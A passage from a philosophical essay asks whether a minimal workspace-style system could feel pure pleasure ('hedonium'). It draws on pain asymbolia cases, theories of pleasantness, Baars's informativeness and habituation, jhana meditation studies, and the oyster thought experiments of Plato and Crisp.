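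Others asked how a symbol could correspond to an object in virtual reality, since the object doesn't exist. Armstrong answered that if a being can never leave a simulation or find evidence of it, the simulation is the reality its symbols are about. This makes his requirement easier to meet, because a designer could give each mind a simulated environment, though she would still need the computing power to run it.

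Another reader suggested that we could reproduce happiness without understanding it or settling what the word means, by copying everything that might plausibly matter in a happy person. This only works if the designer keeps the details, and the purpose of hedonium is to remove them.

### Pain without distress

If valence depends on what receivers do with a signal, it would help to find people in whom only some receivers respond normally. Pain asymbolia, which Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described in 1928, may be such a condition. When the examiner hurt her hand, one of their patients laughed, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held the hand out for more.

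*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients with damage to one side of the brain, caused by strokes in five patients and by bleeding after an injury in the other. They did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional reactions were absent or inadequate. They ignored threatening gestures and seemed unable to learn how to escape or protect themselves. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) summarizes the tests, which included heat, pinpricks, squeezing the Achilles tendon and threatening to push a needle into the eye. Some patients laughed during the painful tests, and none got angry with the examiners.

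The researchers also measured three patients' responses to increasing stimulation. On average, the patients first called it painful at 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between that level and the level they could no longer tolerate was more than 600 percent larger than in the healthy group. The patients apparently recognized pain at roughly the usual level but tolerated far more of it.

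The philosopher Nikola Grahek interpreted asymbolia as pain without painfulness. According to *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, he thought damage to the posterior insula, a region deep in a fold of the cortex, stops the brain from combining the sensory signal with an emotional signal from the limbic system. If so, systems for recognition and speech can receive a pain signal without making it unpleasant. The systems that make it unpleasant are more likely to be among those that failed in the patients, such as those for withdrawal, emotion and learning to escape. This fits the sign argument, since a system can name and record a signal without treating it as good or bad.

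Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that the patients feel ordinary pain but have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies. Their failure to react to threats supports him, because a needle that has not yet touched the eye causes no pain, so a fault in the pain signal alone would not explain why they ignored it. This evidence is not conclusive, because some neurons in and around the insula respond both to painful stimulation and to sights, and damage there could disrupt both reactions. If Klein is right, asymbolia shows what happens to a person who receives pain signals but does not care about the body they concern. Design D does not care about anything, which would count against its feeling pleasure if pleasure depends on caring in the same way.

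Griffith and Kind deny that the patients feel pain at all. They argue that the reports are too inconsistent to support Grahek:

- A patient of Schilder and Stengel who said "it hurts" was answering the leading question "Did that hurt?" She added that she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps her heart hurt.
- In a 1931 study of ten patients, two remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said that they had not felt it.
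- In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that pinpricks hurt, even when they drew blood.
- Many patients also had trouble understanding or producing language, and in five of the ten from 1931 the asymbolia cleared up along with the language problem.

One proposal is to treat asymbolia as a symptom of several different conditions. Duval and Klein (2025) reply that the reasons given are relatively weak, and that nobody can settle the dispute without first deciding how to classify asymbolia as a neurological condition. The criticism seems strongest against the early case reports. Berthier and colleagues, by contrast, accepted only alert, cooperative patients with no confusion and no loss of pain perception, and a patient who misunderstands the word "pain" is unlikely to apply it at close to the normal threshold. However, the threshold measurements come from only three people.

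A patient with nearly the opposite problem, who disliked a stimulus he could barely recognize, supports the idea that recognition and unpleasantness can occur separately. Ploner and colleagues (1999), whom Carruthers quotes, studied a man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that register touch and pain from his left hand. When a laser stimulated the hand, he described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it. He could not describe it further, and rejected every word the researchers offered, including "hot", "burning" and "slight pain".

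Together, these cases suggest that a designer should devote more resources to consumers that give a signal importance than to ones that record or identify it. But the cases concern only displeasure. If Carruthers is right that pleasure and displeasure depend on largely separate networks, the consumers that make pain unpleasant may not be the ones that make coffee pleasant, and no comparable case shows which ones do.

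## Whether pleasantness can be the workspace's only content

The man whose stroke left him with a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he could not identify came close to feeling displeasure and nothing else. But he could tell roughly where in his arm the feeling was, and he was also listening to the researchers' questions. Hedonium would take his condition much further, and pleasantness could be all that a workspace contains in more than one sense:

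- It is the only content at the moment. Design E is in this state whenever the pleasantness has displaced the temperature reading.
- It is the only content the system can ever have, as in Design D.
- It is a quality that some other content has, so the workspace contains nothing unpleasant or neutral, but it must also contain a taste, a warmth or a thought for the pleasantness to belong to.

If pleasantness is always a quality of something else, Designs D and E both lack a part, because nothing in them is pleasant.

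### Pleasantness with nothing that is pleasant

A coffee drinker enjoys the taste of her coffee. Whether she could have that enjoyment without the taste or any other content depends on what pleasure is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, some philosophers define pleasure by how it feels and others by the attitudes of the person who has it.

On the attitude accounts, pleasantness cannot be the workspace's only content, because there must also be a sensation for the attitude to be about. Fred Feldman holds that a sensory pleasure is a sensation that the person is pleased to be having. Chris Heathwood holds that it is a sensation that she wants to be having and believes she is having. None of the five designs contains the belief and desire that Heathwood's account requires.

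Some philosophers who define pleasure by its feel treat pleasantness as a property of other feelings. Ecstasy is florid and contentment mellow, but both are pleasant. On this view, pleasantness cannot exist without a feeling that is pleasant. Massin reaches a similar result. He defines pleasantness as the property that makes a mental episode a pleasure, and argues that every pleasure, even a bodily one, is directed at something. He also denies that a pleasure could be directed only at itself, so he would not accept the self-referring command "More of me!" as the whole content of Design D.

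Eden Lin's view that a sensory pleasure consists of a sensation and a distinct element of pleasantness offers the designer more hope. Feldman describes a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the sea air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, two experiences that seem to have nothing in common. Lin replies that the sensations differ but their pleasantness is the same. If he is right, it makes sense to ask whether pleasantness could occur without any sensation. The answer could still be no, because two elements can be distinct without being separable. Nobody can hear a sound's pitch without its loudness, for example.

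Moods are the best evidence that pleasantness needs no object. People sometimes wake up in a good mood about nothing in particular, and a patient given morphine after an operation may feel wonderful, but not about anything. Massin counts good moods and euphoria as pleasures, so he has to find objects for them. He could say that a mood has a very general object, such as the day ahead or the state of one's body. This fits many good moods, since a cheerful person tends to find the weather, breakfast and the neighbors all slightly better than usual, but it is a less convincing account of the morphine case.

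However, the cheerful person is also looking at the bedroom ceiling, and the patient can feel the bed. These cases suggest that pleasantness need not belong to any particular content, but they do not show that it can occur in a mind with no other contents.

A designer who was unsure whether pleasantness can be the only content could add something for it to belong to. The source unit in Design D might send a pair of numbers, a warmth of 3 and a pleasantness of 8, which the consumers would treat as one pleasant warmth. This would need perhaps one extra unit, and the warmth would not compete with the pleasantness for entry because the two would arrive together. Pleasant warmth is also among the simplest human pleasures.

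### A signal with one possible state

A designer would like the pleasantness to be permanent, and an argument from information theory suggests that a permanent sole content is no content at all. The information in a signal is the amount of uncertainty that it removes. If a signal has several possible states, and each occurs with probability *p*, the average information per reading, in bits, is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

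where the sum runs over all the states. For two equally likely states, this is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. For a signal with only one possible state, *p* is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and H is 0 bits. The table gives values for a signal that is either pleasant or neutral, assuming that each reading is independent of the last.

| Share of readings that are pleasant | Information per reading |
|---|---|
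| 50 percent | 1 bit |
| 90 percent | 0.47 bits |
| 99 percent | 0.08 bits |
| 100 percent | 0 bits |

According to the argument, a content has to give the system information, and a signal that could not have been different gives it none. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) makes the related claim that every conscious content involves an implicit comparison. For example, someone who sees a Dalmatian sees a spotted dog *rather than* a brown dog or a cat.

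This counts against constant pleasantness, but not against pleasantness as the only content. If the signal in Design D varied among four equally likely strengths of pleasantness, it would carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits per reading, and the workspace would still contain only pleasantness.

A constant signal can still mean something, because having a meaning is different from carrying information, which requires reducing someone's uncertainty. In Baars's example, the choice between "war" and "peace" was highly informative to most people in the West in 1945. As the years passed, the message "peace at home" became redundant, but it stayed true and kept its meaning.

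A defender of the argument can reply that these messages mean something only because alternatives exist. The word "peace" belongs to a language that also has a word for war, and people would act differently if they heard that word instead. A signal that can only ever have one value would need to get its meaning in some other way. This is a problem for Design A, but less of one for Design D if its consumers would treat an unpleasant signal differently. The information argument therefore adds little to the earlier objection that nothing in Design A makes its signal one of pleasure.

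One could also claim that the amount of information matters, so that a more predictable pleasure is weaker. This doesn't fit everyday pleasures well, since a warm bath is still enjoyable when it is exactly as warm as one expected. Suppose, though, that a pleasant reading gives as many units of pleasure as it carries bits, a rule that nobody in this debate defends. A reading with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the average pleasure over time is *p* log₂(1/*p*). This is greatest when *p* is about 0.37, where it comes to 0.53 units. To maximize average pleasure, a designer would then have to leave the system without pleasure 63 percent of the time.

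### Whether a permanent pleasure would fade

Baars's claim that conscious contents must be informative raises a more serious problem, because it rests on evidence about experience. It concerns what the receivers can still learn, rather than how many states the signal has. Baars describes a 1960 experiment in which Pritchard, Heron and Hebb attached a tiny projector to a contact lens, so that an image moved with the eye and stayed on the same part of the retina. The image faded within seconds. People normally go on seeing a thing they stare at because their eyes are never quite still. Baars thinks pleasures are subject to similar effects. Even delicious food becomes less noticeable after the first mouthful, and people who get a better income, job or partner report great happiness for a while and then get used to it.

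The five-unit version of Design D would have the same difficulty, because its memory's running average starts at 6 and closes a tenth of the gap to the signal at each broadcast. The evaluation measures that gap. If the signal stays at 8, the evaluation is 2 at the first broadcast, 1.8 at the second, 1.62 at the third and below 0.1 by the thirtieth. At one broadcast every 100 to 200 milliseconds, the rate that Baars and colleagues estimate for the brain, this takes three to six seconds. If the consumers stopped supporting a content once the evaluation fell below 0.1, the pleasure would last no longer than that.

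The designer could try to prevent the fading in several ways.

| Method | Effect on the evaluation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the signal by 0.2 at each broadcast | Stays at 2 | The signal passes 200 in about three minutes |
| Alternate the signal between 8 and 4 | Alternates between about 2 and −2 | Half the readings are disappointing |
| Reset the memory to 6 after each broadcast | Stays at 2 | The system never learns anything |
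| Make the consumers support the signal whatever the evaluation | Falls to 0 | The support no longer depends on information |

Resetting the memory is the simplest way to keep the evaluation from falling, and it seems to satisfy Baars's condition. Each time the signal arrives, the stored expectation is 6 and the signal is 8, so the broadcast reduces uncertainty, much as a person who forgets a joke overnight can laugh at it every morning. But Baars thinks the main function of consciousness is to let many sources of knowledge work together on something new, and a system that forgets everything gets no benefit from that. He would have to accept that a content can be informative without being useful, or else require the receivers to keep what they learn, in which case no constant pleasure could be permanent.

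Forcing the consumers to support the signal keeps Baars's feedback loop but removes his reason for it. Baars compares the feedback to television ratings, and forced support is like ratings from viewers who were paid to watch. If such a system still felt pleasure, informativeness would not be a condition for consciousness, only the human brain's way of deciding how to use a very small workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Baars's feedback requirement but leave it out of their conditions for consciousness.

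The human evidence does not settle which view is right, because people nearly always have something else to become aware of. The ganzfeld, a completely uniform visual field such as a dense, bright mist, comes closest to an exception. People who look at one sometimes find that brightness and color disappear, though they remain conscious. But they still have thoughts and bodily feelings, so the ganzfeld does not show what would happen to a content that nothing else could replace.

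### Meditation and awareness without content

Many contemplative traditions describe states in which thoughts and perceptions fall away. In *A scientific approach to silent consciousness*, Baars (2013) defines "silent consciousness" as consciousness without reportable contents and suggests that meditators reach it partly through repetition. They may repeat a syllable, chant or breathing technique for thousands of hours, and the repeated item fades from consciousness, as his theory implies. Yet they rarely report boredom, and often describe the silence as blissful. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that every conscious content must be informative, since the bliss seems to last while nothing new arrives. He does not discuss the conflict in the article.

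Baars proposes an experiment to find out when such silences occur. Meditators would listen for short gaps in a continuous sound. If a mental silence blocked the sound, a meditator might report a gap where there was none, and researchers could then check for a corresponding change in the brain at that time. This would be better evidence than a description given afterwards, though an ordinary lapse of attention could produce the same mistake.

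Consciousness with no content would be a problem for global workspace theory because, as *Consciousness Without Content* (2020) points out, a person would be conscious while nothing was being broadcast. A workspace theorist could answer that the workspace then represents itself. The article replies that a representation of the workspace would still be a content, and that keeping any content in the workspace takes attention and monitoring. The theorist may be able to accept this reply, since the theory needs only one very thin content to be broadcast.

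Most written evidence for contentless states comes from teachers and experts. *Silence in Shamatha, Transcendental, and Stillness Meditation* (2020) compares their texts on three practices. In Shamatha, a Tibetan Buddhist practice, meditators concentrate on an object and release it only at a very advanced stage. In Transcendental Meditation, they silently repeat a mantra until they lose awareness of it. These descriptions are useful, but their writers already know what their tradition expects meditators to find.

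The states most relevant to hedonium are the jhanas, a series of eight states of absorption that Buddhist meditators enter through sustained concentration. Practitioners describe the early ones as full of joy and bliss. In the interviews for *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* (2024), practitioners said that they focused on the breath or an inner light, that this seemed to produce joy and calm, and that the joy and calm then helped them stay focused. This loop resembles the one Baars describes, except that the content appears to last because it is pleasant, not because the receivers still have something to learn from it. If the reports are accurate, a designer might be able to prevent fading by letting the pleasantness hold attention directly, as the attention unit in Design D was meant to do. But the breath or the light is also in the workspace, so the joy is not its only content.

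*Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* (2024) notes that few researchers had looked for the neural basis of these states because skilled practitioners are so rare. The study scanned one practitioner 27 times over five days. Measurements of several brain networks were more consistent once the researchers adjusted for the practitioner's reported experience, which is some evidence that the reports track real differences.

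A later preprint, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025), extended the work to a group. The study used a 7-tesla scanner to compare the eight jhanas with counting and memory tasks in 20 practitioners. Its main measure of local activity was how closely each small brain region fluctuates in step with its neighbors. During the jhanas, this measure was lower than in the control tasks in the prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, and higher in sensory areas at the back of the brain. Compared with brain maps associated with psychological terms in earlier studies, the jhana results resembled the maps for attention and planning, and differed most from those for emotion, valence and autobiographical memory.

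Yang and colleagues argue that vivid states with so little content are hard to explain with the neuronal version of the theory. The lower prefrontal values fit poorly with that version, which gives the prefrontal cortex a large role. But the theory does not require a stream of thoughts, and a person absorbed in bliss may be broadcasting only bliss. Local synchrony also does not measure whether one region makes its contents available to others. The results for pleasure are puzzling too. Studies mostly link valence to the orbitofrontal cortex, so one might expect a blissful state to show up there. Either the measure does not detect pleasure or this kind of bliss works differently from the enjoyment of coffee.

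The jhanas also do not clearly combine great pleasure with minimal content. The joy is strongest in the early states, while sensory content and thoughts about oneself fall away most in the later ones, which practitioners describe as formless and spacious. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (2025), a study of a single meditator, the participant rated bliss in the second state, "cool bliss" in the third and equanimity in the fourth. The bliss ratings had no detectable relationship with the brain patterns the researchers identified. Ratings of physical sensations in the formless states did correlate with those patterns, at 0.60, so bodily sensations had apparently not vanished from every session.

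At most, then, these studies support a state in which pleasantness is nearly the only content for a while. They don't support designs without consumer systems, because the meditators still have such systems. They can enter the states deliberately, remember them, compare them and describe them to researchers, and could presumably get up and leave if a smoke alarm sounded. Their memory, planning and speech may be mostly idle during the bliss, but on the usual statement of the theory the bliss is still available to these systems. Design A has no systems to which its signal could be available, so it resembles a meditator only in its lack of other contents.

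### The life of an oyster

Plato considered a creature much closer to Design A. In the *Philebus* (21a–d), Protarchus, who is defending the life of pleasure, tells Socrates that he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Socrates replies that if he had nothing but pleasure, he would lack the memory to recall that he had ever enjoyed himself, the true judgment to think that he was enjoying himself now, and the power to calculate that he would enjoy himself later. Socrates concludes that this would be the life of a sea creature (a mollusc in some translations, a jellyfish in others), and Protarchus has no answer.

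The abilities that Socrates removes are much the same as the consumer systems of global workspace theory. He asks whether anyone would choose such a life, and his wording implies that the creature enjoys itself, since he says it could not judge that it was enjoying itself even when it was. A workspace theorist who accepts the ambitious reading would go further and say that a creature that has lost every system that could use its pleasure has no pleasure, so there is nothing to choose. If it has kept some consumers, such as the ones that control its movements, the theory gives no clear answer about whether it feels pleasure.

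In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul waiting to be born, to whom an angel offers either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn's life is successful, varied and 77 years long. The oyster is assumed to feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath, but the angel can make its life as long as the soul likes. If, for illustration, Haydn got 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster got 1, the oyster would match Haydn's total of 7,700 after 7,700 years and then exceed it. Many people would still choose to be Haydn, however long the oyster lived.

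That preference is evidence against the view that only the total amount of pleasure matters, but not evidence that the oyster feels nothing, because Crisp stipulates that it feels pleasure. Conversely, a hedonist might agree that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's and still doubt that a system as simple as Design D could live such a life.

A hedonist could also reply that people reject the oyster's life because they imagine being bored by it. Boredom seems to require some memory of how long things have stayed the same, which the oyster may not have. Baars's account supports part of this reply but makes the oyster's life harder to sustain, because an oyster that could learn would get used to its mild pleasure and stop feeling it unless the pleasure varied or served some goal. An unvarying pleasure would last longest in a creature that could not remember the previous moment,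 as in the life Socrates describes to Protarchus.
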